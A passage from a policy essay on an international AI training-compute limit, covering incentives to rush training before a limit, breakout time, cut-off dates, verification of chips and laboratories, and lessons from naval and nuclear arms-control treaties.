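That protection fails if the state gets its chips first. A government could stockpile them before the limit takes effect, or seize a foreign company's data centre on its own territory. The opportunities are growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in a group of large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe. In Finke's scenario, a state that was far behind acquires enough chips for one training run at the treaty's limit, and from then on its progress depends mainly on how fast it can put up a building for them. The lower the parties set the limit, the fewer chips the outside state needs to match what they are still allowed to train.

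## Would developers rush to train before an AI limit began?

A credible future limit on AI training makes training now more valuable. Economists call this an announcement effect, because people change their behaviour when a rule becomes likely, before it takes effect.

Suppose a developer plans a large training run for next year, and a limit may forbid it by then. Training this year instead would cost an extra $100 million, because the developer would have to rent chips at short notice. If the limit arrives, the finished model will be worth $1 billion. If it doesn't, the developer has paid for its hurry and gained little. Rushing is worthwhile when

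p × V > c

where p is the probability that the limit arrives before the planned run, V is what the model is worth under the limit, and c is the extra cost of hurrying. In the example, the developer should rush once p passes 10%, so a rush could start while a treaty still looks unlikely. The limit may also raise V, because nobody bound by it can train a rival to the last large models. If that doubles V, the developer should rush once p passes 5%.

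No treaty has yet tested this in AI. The best measurements come from forests and fuel markets.

### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of an endangered species, but only where the species lives. The owner of a suitable forest with none of the animals in it can cut down the trees, but may lose that right if the animals move in first.

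Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied this choice in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Guidelines at the time required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Keeping 200 acres of mature pine for one colony meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

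The data cover 1,199 forest plots surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990, by which time owners had harvested 385 of them. To measure the threat of regulation, Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They controlled for timber age and value, site quality and the kind of pine. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger in the areas with the most woodpeckers than in areas with few. The effect of colonies within 5 miles was in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because some plots that close to the birds were already under restrictions.

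Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly early. The average would be the same if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. If AI developers behaved similarly, most might keep to their plans while one or two with a lot at stake rushed, and a single oversized model might be enough to upset a treaty.

The effect may also depend on how harsh the rule is. In a draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had proposed halving the acreage per colony, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who protected an agreed number of birds. Those changes might explain the difference, though the timing alone can't prove it. Announcing where a rule will apply can have a similar effect to the presence of birds. In *Is the Endangered Species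 Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimate that publishing a habitat map brought land development forward by about a year.

### The green paradox

Owners of oil and coal face the same choice on a larger scale. If governments announce that they will restrict fossil fuels in 2050, an owner who had planned to sell then will try to sell sooner. The extra supply lowers today's price, so people burn more fuel and emissions rise until the restriction begins. Economists call this the green paradox.

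The green paradox is hard to test because nobody can directly observe what oil producers expect. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, used a prediction market where people bet on whether the Waxman-Markey bill, an American plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions, would pass. On days in 2009 and 2010 when the bill's chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell, and it fell most for the most distant deliveries. A temporary glut would have moved near-term prices most.

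The effect was stronger on days when the bill's odds of passing moved a lot. Those moves mostly followed committee meetings scheduled well in advance, which a day's oil price could hardly have influenced, so the effect probably didn't arise because cheap oil made the bill easier to pass. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%. The bill never became law, but they calculate that debating it still added about 8 million tonnes of consumption.

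Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that coal futures prices rose when the Senate's effort collapsed in April 2010. He estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, or roughly 0.2% of annual US emissions. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding that week, which makes the price movement hard to interpret.

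Other evidence suggests that the rush can be small. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, studied American coal between the announcement of limits on acid rain and their start. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but they did not switch to dirtier coal. Market conditions and other regulations largely prevented a rush to pollute before the limits began.

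An announced limit also discourages investment. Investors avoid building coal plants that will lose money for most of their lives. *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies* reports computer simulations in which investors abandon coal plants up to ten years before the policy begins, so emissions fall on balance during the wait. *Coal phase-out*, from PIK, the German climate institute behind the work, adds that emissions rise only if the carbon price starts very late and very low. The result also assumes that governments can commit to a strong policy.

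An AI limit would probably discourage investment less. A data centre that can no longer train the largest models can still run existing ones, so its owner has less reason to cancel it. A developer can also rush a training run in weeks using chips it already has, whereas cancelling construction reduces training only later.

Oil also differs from computation because a barrel left in the ground can be sold later, while an idle chip's computing time is lost. Developers could still rush to train before a limit began. *Announcing climate policy* shows, in a theoretical model, that announcing a carbon tax early can raise emissions even when fuel is not scarce.

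### What Chinese companies bought before export controls

The nearest evidence in AI concerns chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with weaker versions, including the A800, that it could still sell there. In 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, fearing that Washington would ban the A800 too, according to a Financial Times report relayed by DatacenterDynamics. They expected to receive $1 billion worth that year, including about 100,000 A800s, and the rest in 2024.

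In October 2023, the US government announced new curbs on AI chip exports, which were due to take effect thirty days after publication, as Nvidia (2023) told investors. Nvidia then tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023), so the seller rushed as well as the buyers. But Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that about a week after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the curbs applied to its main AI chips immediately.

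The largest rush came in early 2025, over the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. A source quoted in Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* put the three companies' rush orders at over $12 billion. They had asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The companies had started preparing the year before, and one Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that "it wasn't banned at the time." Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth when the United States began requiring export licences in April.

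Purchases of chipmaking machines rose too. Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion worth from the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The figure comes from a House Select Committee on the CCP investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which also found that most of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits, went to China that year. But these are annual totals, and China was expanding its chip industry anyway, so it is unclear how much of the buying was a rush to beat new rules.

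None of these figures shows a developer starting a training run earlier than planned. The controls cut off the supply of chips but left companies free to train, so the obvious response was to buy chips early. Demand for AI in China was also surging after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, so some of the orders would have come without any threat of a ban. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, and an engineer told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers trained many of their large models on older stocks of more powerful chips.

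Still, the stockpile could have supported large training runs. According to Nikkei Asia, an H20 has about a tenth of an H100's power for training, so a million H20s would equal 100,000 H100s. A developer that could connect them all would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at the speed assumed earlier. The companies received fewer than a million, but the episode shows that large firms will quickly spend billions when they expect to lose access to something.

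### What keeps its value under the limit?

A developer expecting a limit on training could hurry to obtain several things, and they would not all be equally useful afterwards.

| What a developer could rush | Use once the limit binds | How its value falls |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | The resulting model, if the run finishes in time | An unfinished run is nearly worthless unless the treaty lets it continue |
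| A stock of chips | Permitted training, experiments and running models | Chips fail, and newer designs overtake them |
| An unreleased model | Commercial work, research and teaching smaller models | Rivals' permitted models catch up as methods improve |
| Research results | Getting more out of each permitted run | Others learn or rediscover them |

The catch-up formula also gives the time a rushed model would stay ahead of models trained within the limit. A model trained with five times the permitted computation would lead for about 18 months if other developers' methods improved threefold a year, and for about seven months if they improved sixteenfold. The lead would last longer if the treaty also slowed research into methods, or if the owner kept improving the model with small amounts of permitted training.

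A developer that keeps its model private also protects its lead from distillation, in which rivals train their own models on its model's outputs. Research results are even easier to hide, although methods tested only in small experiments may work less well than expected at full scale.

A finished AI model is more useful than a finished warhead test. A state learns from a test whether a design works, then stores the warheads, which it can't use to design their successors. A developer can copy its model onto thousands of chips and have it write software, run experiments and produce training data for the next model, all without starting a forbidden training run.

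### Does a more capable starting point shorten breakout time?

Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decided to stop complying. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this measure to set limits on the country's centrifuges and uranium. Under those limits, Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to react.

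Some people want an AI limit set low enough that the parties would have time to notice a violation before the violator reached the dangerous capability. They argue that a higher limit would shorten this breakout time, because a violator would start closer to that capability and have better models to help with the remaining research.

An example separates these two effects. Suppose each fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes researchers a year without AI's help. A violator would then need two years if it started 60% of the way there, and one year if it started at 80%. Suppose also that a model at the 60% level makes research 1.25 times as fast, and a model at the 80% level makes it twice as fast. The violator now needs 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 years from 60%, and only six months from 80%. If the other parties need a year to detect the violation and respond, they have time when the violator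 starts at 60% but not when it starts at 80%. A last-minute training run that moved the starting point from 60% to 80% could therefore make an otherwise workable agreement unenforceable.

The weakest assumption is that AI doubles the pace of research. If coding takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project takes 76% as long as before, so research speeds up by only about a third. The team still has to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. Doubling the overall pace would require AI to speed up much more of the work.

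Ho's April 2026 judgement that AI was not yet transforming AI research may be out of date, because developers have since released stronger models. Trammell's doubts about dividing up the work still apply, and developers still need chips. More code or faster individual tasks would not show that AI is transforming research, because neither measures how much sooner a team finishes a better model.

If the speed-ups were only 1.1 and 1.3, breakout would take about 20 months from 60% and nine months from 80%, so the higher starting point would still cut the time by more than half. The case for a lower limit therefore does not depend on AI automating its own development, although automation would strengthen it. The example assumes that people can say how far away a dangerous capability is, which nobody can do with much confidence.

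### How could a treaty remove the gain from rushing?

A treaty could set a cut-off date before signature and prohibit the use of any oversized model trained after it. A developer that rushed to finish a model after that date but before the limit began would have spent its money on a model it could not use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a similar cut-off date. But if negotiators picked the date in public, developers could rush to beat it. If they chose a date already past, a state whose developers had recently finished a large model would push for a later one, while its rivals would push for an earlier one. Some developers would also lose the use of models they had trained in good faith.

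A cut-off date deters a developer from rushing only if the developer believes the date will be kept and enforced. In the opening example, if the developer puts the chance of a limit at 50%, rushing is worthwhile unless it thinks the cut-off is more than 80% likely to survive the negotiations and make its model worthless. A rule that many people expect the parties to waive would not deter it, and neither would a rule that inspectors could not enforce because they could not tell when a model was trained.

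Governments could instead freeze large training runs while they negotiate. The closest proposal is Finke's two-stage agreement, in which the limit binds from the start. The parties use the first stage to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke contrasts this with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research and imposed no binding cuts. He thinks AI changes too fast for the parties to postpone restraint.

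An interim freeze needs its own agreement, however, and developers can anticipate that too. Once the freeze starts, whoever is ahead has a reason to prolong the talks, and whoever is behind has a reason to leave them. Governments can restrain their own companies without waiting for others. In January 2026, Beijing reportedly asked some technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chip, partly to stop them from stockpiling it before the government decided whether to allow it, according to RTÉ. Beijing's aim was to protect China's chip industry, but a government preparing to sign a training limit could give its developers a similar instruction.

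A treaty could also let developers keep models trained during the interval but restrict how they use them. For example, it might allow a model to answer customers' questions but not to help with AI research. That would address breakout time directly and let the public keep some of the benefit. In the example with a 50% chance of a limit, the restrictions would have to cut the model's value from $1 billion to below $200 million to make rushing unprofitable. They would also be hard to police, because outsiders would see little evidence that a company's own researchers were using a model. A government that wanted the model for military or intelligence work might not care about its commercial value.

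Shortening the gap between signature and effect is simpler. The US government did this with its 2023 chip rule, cutting a thirty-day wait to about a week. The run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP described earlier takes 26 days on ten thousand chips, so a developer of that size could not start and finish it in a week, though one with forty thousand chips could just manage it. A short gap also doesn't prevent developers from starting runs during the talks, and Chinese buyers were preparing for the H20 ban months before it came. One government can change its own rule overnight, but a treaty usually has to wait for several legislatures to approve it unless the signatories agree to apply it provisionally.

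The most promising combination is an early freeze with a cut-off on the day it is announced. If the talks succeed, nobody can use a model that exceeds the limit and was finished after that day. If they fail, developers can resume, having lost some time. Developers would have no known period in which to rush, but rumours of the announcement could still prompt them to do so. No government has tried this with AI training.

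### Preparing for the day a limit ends

A limit with a fixed end date also creates a risk of a rush after it expires. Finke warns that if developers are confident the parties won't renew the limit, they can use the time before expiry to prepare for a burst of development. They could order chips, build data centres and design the first large model while still obeying the limit on training.

If a limit lasts five years and a developer doubles its stock of chips every year, it will have 32 times as many chips at the end as at the start. In the meantime, it could earn money by running existing models on them. The models it trains in the first few months after the limit ends could use far more computation than any the parties had studied during the limit, so the safety research might not apply to them. The parties could also cap chips or preparatory work, but Finke notes that this would make the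 agreement harder to enforce.

An end date also lets companies that want to resume training time their lobbying for just before the renewal decision, when they have most to gain from influencing governments. If the limit lapses when talks fail, they may have a reason to obstruct agreement on new terms. Finke nevertheless recommends an initial term of five years, after which parties that can't agree on conditions for relaxing the limit may extend it by two years or end it. States are more likely to join if they can see a way out, and a date is easy to verify.

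He also envisages raising the compute limit in steps once the agreed conditions are met, rather than removing it all at once. Small steps would make a large stock of chips less useful on any one day. If the steps depended on safety progress instead of dates, developers would also find it harder to time their preparations, but they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that progress.

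## What can be verified about outsiders, and about work done before signature?

A compute limit and a cut-off date both depend on verification. Parties have agreed to admit inspectors, who can count their chips and question their staff once the limit binds. To check what a party did before it joined, inspectors have to rely on old records and people's memories. Outsiders have not agreed to inspections, so other governments can only watch them from a distance.

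### Checking parties once the limit binds

Inspectors would probably start with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that each party declare its large computing clusters, meaning those with thousands of high-end chips, and what it used them for. Inspectors then check four things:

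1. whether the declared work took place as described;
2. whether that work obeyed the rules;
3. whether the declared clusters also did undeclared work;
4. whether the party has clusters that it did not declare.

A state that wants to cheat will do it where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state will hide a cluster, and the system will have only a 30% chance of catching it.

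Baker and colleagues describe six layers of tools and argue that each could eventually carry out all four checks. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, which would let a chip run only approved system software and keep a signed log of its work. Inspectors could test this log without seeing the developer's secrets. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of some of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted existing ones with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break today's versions, and a government may not trust a chip that its rival supplied.

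Two more layers add devices to chips already in use. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would record physical signs such as power use, and a separate secure cluster would rerun samples of the declared work to check whether they produce the declared results. Both sides would have to trust that the cluster would not leak their models, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "a tall order".

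The sensors would also have to be accurate. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million of them, or 8%. Inspectors who can account for only 90% of the site's capacity therefore can't rule out a forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

The last three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They need little or no new technology, so Baker and colleagues think governments could use them soonest. It is unclear how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff being questioned can lie.

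In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how soon some of these tools could be ready. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. One design for a secure processor that monitors an AI chip could be ready in less than two years, and technicians could then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other mechanisms need years of research first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) still gave monitoring by special hardware its lowest grade, which means that no working prototype exists or that important details are undecided.

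| Tool | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Buyers can resell or smuggle chips |
| Inspecting data centres | High | A count of chips does not show what they ran |
| Whistleblower channels | High | Insiders may stay silent |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Medium | They see trade secrets |
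| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium | Older chips can still train |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Hardware that monitors or restricts a chip's work | Low | A state may break it or distrust its maker |

The grades measure only whether the technology is ready. A tool with a high grade may still fail because a government refuses access.

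Inspectors' access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when many of them train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and equipment, but not the developer's code. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the party could switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. A shutdown also prevents the party from using those chips for anything the agreement permits.

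### What did a party have before it joined?

Inspectors can confirm that a declared cluster exists by visiting it. It is much harder to establish that the declaration leaves nothing out, which arms controllers call the completeness problem.

The best precedent is South Africa. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October, but did not mention that it had once had nuclear weapons. Inspectors could measure the uranium on the list, but they also had to judge whether the list was complete, so they began to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six bombs and taken them apart before joining. The IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team, visited the programme's former sites and interviewed people who had worked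 there.

The South African government had destroyed much of the programme's technical paperwork. But all the uranium that enters an enrichment plant leaves as either product or waste, so the inspectors could compare the plant's operating records with the quantities of both. The figures did not match perfectly at first. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared, and reported no sign that anything was missing. This did not prove that nothing was missing, even though the inspectors had spent almost two years working with a government that wanted them to succeed.

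### A census of chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. Only three companies make their fast memory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to the memory. Inspectors could use these companies' records to estimate how many finished chips exist, then trace the chips through sales records to their buyers and count them in the buyers' data centres. Subtracting that count from the estimate would give the number of chips still missing.

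Public information can reveal much about who owns the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a database of chip sales built from financial reports, company disclosures and other sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, without naming companies, and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

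Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the data centres for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Unlike Epoch AI, a government could demand addresses from companies on its own territory.

Sales records are least useful when a buyer wants to hide a chip's destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest are inferred.

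The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, and estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% sounds small. But 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 303,000 chips. If each is equivalent to an H100 and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then in a year they could perform

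303,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is enough for a single run 380 times the illustrative limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

One project is very unlikely to control all the missing chips, since many will be broken or will belong to small companies that never reported them. But a project with a tenth of them could still exceed the limit 38 times over. A census could rule out a breach of the limit within a year only if it left fewer than about 800 chips untraced, or one in 25,000, and no census is likely to be that good.

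A higher limit would be easier to verify. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need about 79,000 hidden chips, roughly a quarter of those missing in the example. A lower limit gives other states more warning of a breakout, but it also makes a small hidden stock of chips more dangerous.

The hidden stock should shrink if the parties control the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. If a fifth of the 303,000 chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 100,000 would be left after five years. Better training methods could offset much of that loss.

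### Why models and research results are harder to trace

Even a perfect chip census would not show how a company had used its chips. At the speed assumed here, a company that had 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year could have used at most about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it might have used them to train one huge model, run thousands of experiments or answer customers' questions.

Inspectors can't account for the resulting models with a material balance, as they can for uranium. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it doesn't use up the original, so a hidden copy leaves no gap in any inventory. A research result may be a few lines of code, or something an engineer remembers. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on chips partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space.

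AI companies routinely save logs of the jobs they run, and inspectors could compare these with electricity bills and former employees' memories. But companies can delete logs, as South Africa destroyed its papers, and a gap would justify suspicion without showing what the company ran during that time. A developer could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each model (a short code computed from its weights) with a neutral body on the cut-off date. A later match would show that the model existed by then. Inspectors still wouldn't know whether the developer had unregistered models, especially ones it used only for its own research.

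Some researchers want to monitor research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, covering covert projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips and the wider spread of AI capabilities. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. These mechanisms would mainly help after an agreement begins, and they could not remove knowledge that a developer had gained before then.

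### Watching a state that admits no inspectors

Governments observe outsiders with what arms-control treaties call national technical means: their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other state's consent.

The largest AI sites are easy to see. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. Almost all that power turns into heat, so a big site needs big cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers estimate the capacity of American sites from pictures of that equipment, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. An outsider may not publish its permits, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images provide an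 independent check when permits and company publications are not enough.

The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the largest run each site could complete in a year at the speed assumed here.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
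| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large facility that is difficult to conceal | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or chillers far too large for the building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site with a thousand chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and still look like a supermarket from above. Training spread over many small sites is harder to see than training at one large site.

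The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the boundary applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think other states could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

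Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and other states would need help from the local power company, which an outsider has no reason to allow. An outsider can also keep surveillance aircraft out of its airspace, though it can't stop satellites from passing overhead.

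Satellite images also show little about what a data centre is doing, because the same building can be used to train a forbidden model or run an existing one. If an outsider trains openly and releases its models, other states can test them, but only after the training is over, and the outsider may withhold its best model. The most useful warning probably comes earlier, while the site is under construction, but a state that already has a suitable building gives no such warning.

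Trade records work best against an outsider that depends on imports. If the parties know how many chips they sold to a small state, they can estimate the most it could train, not counting smuggled chips. The United States has already gone beyond trade records by secretly tracking AI shipments to see if they ended up in China (Nusca, 2025). For a state that makes its own chips, such as China, other governments would have to estimate production from factories, equipment and imported memory.

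Informants and intercepted messages might reveal things that images and invoices can't, such as the purpose of a training run. A frontier project needs skilled researchers, whose colleagues may notice when they stop publishing or move to an unfamiliar employer. Barnett and colleagues give espionage their highest grade for readiness. Yet the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means" of monitoring AI computing power, which suggests it does not consider the agencies' present methods sufficient.

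Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can give reliable odds of finding a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate them, because they depend on secret capabilities. The Plan A team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them. The 98.5% figure refers to tracing chips, not to the chance of finding a hidden project.

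Using several methods together makes detection more likely. Suppose satellites, trade records and informants each have a 40% chance of exposing a project within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In practice, a government that conceals its purchases carefully will probably also choose its staff carefully, so the true figure would be lower. Even a 22% chance of escaping notice for a year may be too high if, as in the repeated game, what matters is how long a violator can develop alone.

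### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), Choussat and Khoja argued that governments don't need to wait for better technology. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything.

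Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to enforce quite detailed rules. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computation and check whether they are forbidden research. They could see which skills a set of training data is meant to improve, and how long AI agents work without supervision. AI systems could search the logs and pass anything suspicious to a person. Companies already collect much of this information, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes.

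Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic about how quickly auditors could start. They expect in-house auditors to take significant effort to set up, and say that no working prototypes of automated ones exist. A company's own logs may also be unreliable, because a government that wanted to cheat could order the company to show inspectors an edited version. People on site might notice that the machines were busier than the logs showed, but someone would still have to do the kind of accounting that Baker and colleagues describe.

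Secrecy is the more serious objection. To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to read the code and results that give a company its lead. Baker and colleagues observe that governments would accept past verification systems only if these avoided leaking dangerous military information and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. Their own tools are designed to answer a narrow question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, and reveal nothing else. But a narrow purpose may not be enough to win acceptance, since Khrushchev would allow only a few visits a year by inspectors looking only for signs of a nuclear explosion.

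Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Employees change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a foreign government can bribe them or break into the network. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon obtain the same methods anyway.

The argument is partly right but overstated. Chinese models have still trailed American ones by months, so whatever leaked did not let Chinese developers catch up immediately. Official read-only access would be faster and more complete than theft. The leader would also lose more from it than the follower, and the follower might end up much closer to the frontier if the agreement later collapsed. The United States would have to decide that slowing China was worth giving up part of its lead.

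Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan with the inspections that began in the late 1980s, when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn how to build a better system, a risk that counting warheads did not carry.

The plan also does not cover undeclared laboratories. Choussat and Khoja propose finding these by comparing chip producers' records with the chips in declared projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. If that comparison left a million chips unexplained, inspectors at the known companies could do little about them.

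### Who allows inspection first?

Before accepting a limit, governments want to know that they can verify it. But the most informative verification methods require access to another country's data centres and laboratories, which a country would normally grant only as part of an agreement. If each side waits for the other to grant access first, neither gets the evidence it wants.

Untested tools make this worse. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers have made substantial progress. They call for pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the tools. The most realistic trial would be on a foreign rival's machines, but if the tool worked, the host would have exposed information before receiving any promise in return, and if it failed, both sides would know how to cheat.

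To prepare for a treaty, a government can register the chips on its territory, test monitoring devices in its own data centres and improve its intelligence without anyone else's permission. Scher and Thiergart add that many of the same tools would help to enforce domestic rules, so the work would be useful even without a treaty. According to Choussat and Khoja, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop such tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

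According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Even with better tools, it can only help governments that would accept a limit if they trusted the others to keep it. Those governments also have to consider what each inspection would reveal, and whether it would detect a violation soon enough to be useful.

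Waiting makes the chip census harder. In 2026 alone, Nvidia is expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole stock of 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. If 1.5% of the new chips also went missing before anyone kept a register, the hidden stock would grow by about 345,000.

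## Which treaty terms draw outsiders in or limit the harm they do?

Inspectors can't enter a state that never agreed to admit them, and satellites would miss much of what it does. The parties to an AI limit therefore need terms that make staying out less attractive, or that let them respond if an outsider's progress threatens them. The Montreal Protocol did the first by barring its members from some trade with outsiders. The London naval treaties did the second by letting their parties exceed the limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them.

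### The naval escalator

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused the same limits, so the three parties added an escalator clause, Article 21, which let a party exceed its quota if it thought an outsider's new ships "materially affected" its security. That party had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, and they could then add in proportion in the same class of ship. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

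By then Japan was becoming an outsider itself. It had walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, after the United States and Britain refused it naval equality. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed that March no longer capped each navy's total tonnage. It limited only the size and guns of individual ships, and it contained two escalator clauses.

The first escalator was automatic. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any of the five powers from the Washington conference had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The second escalator left more to judgement. If an outsider ordered, built or bought a ship that broke the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It had to notify the others and discuss how to keep the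 departures small, and it could go ahead after three months.

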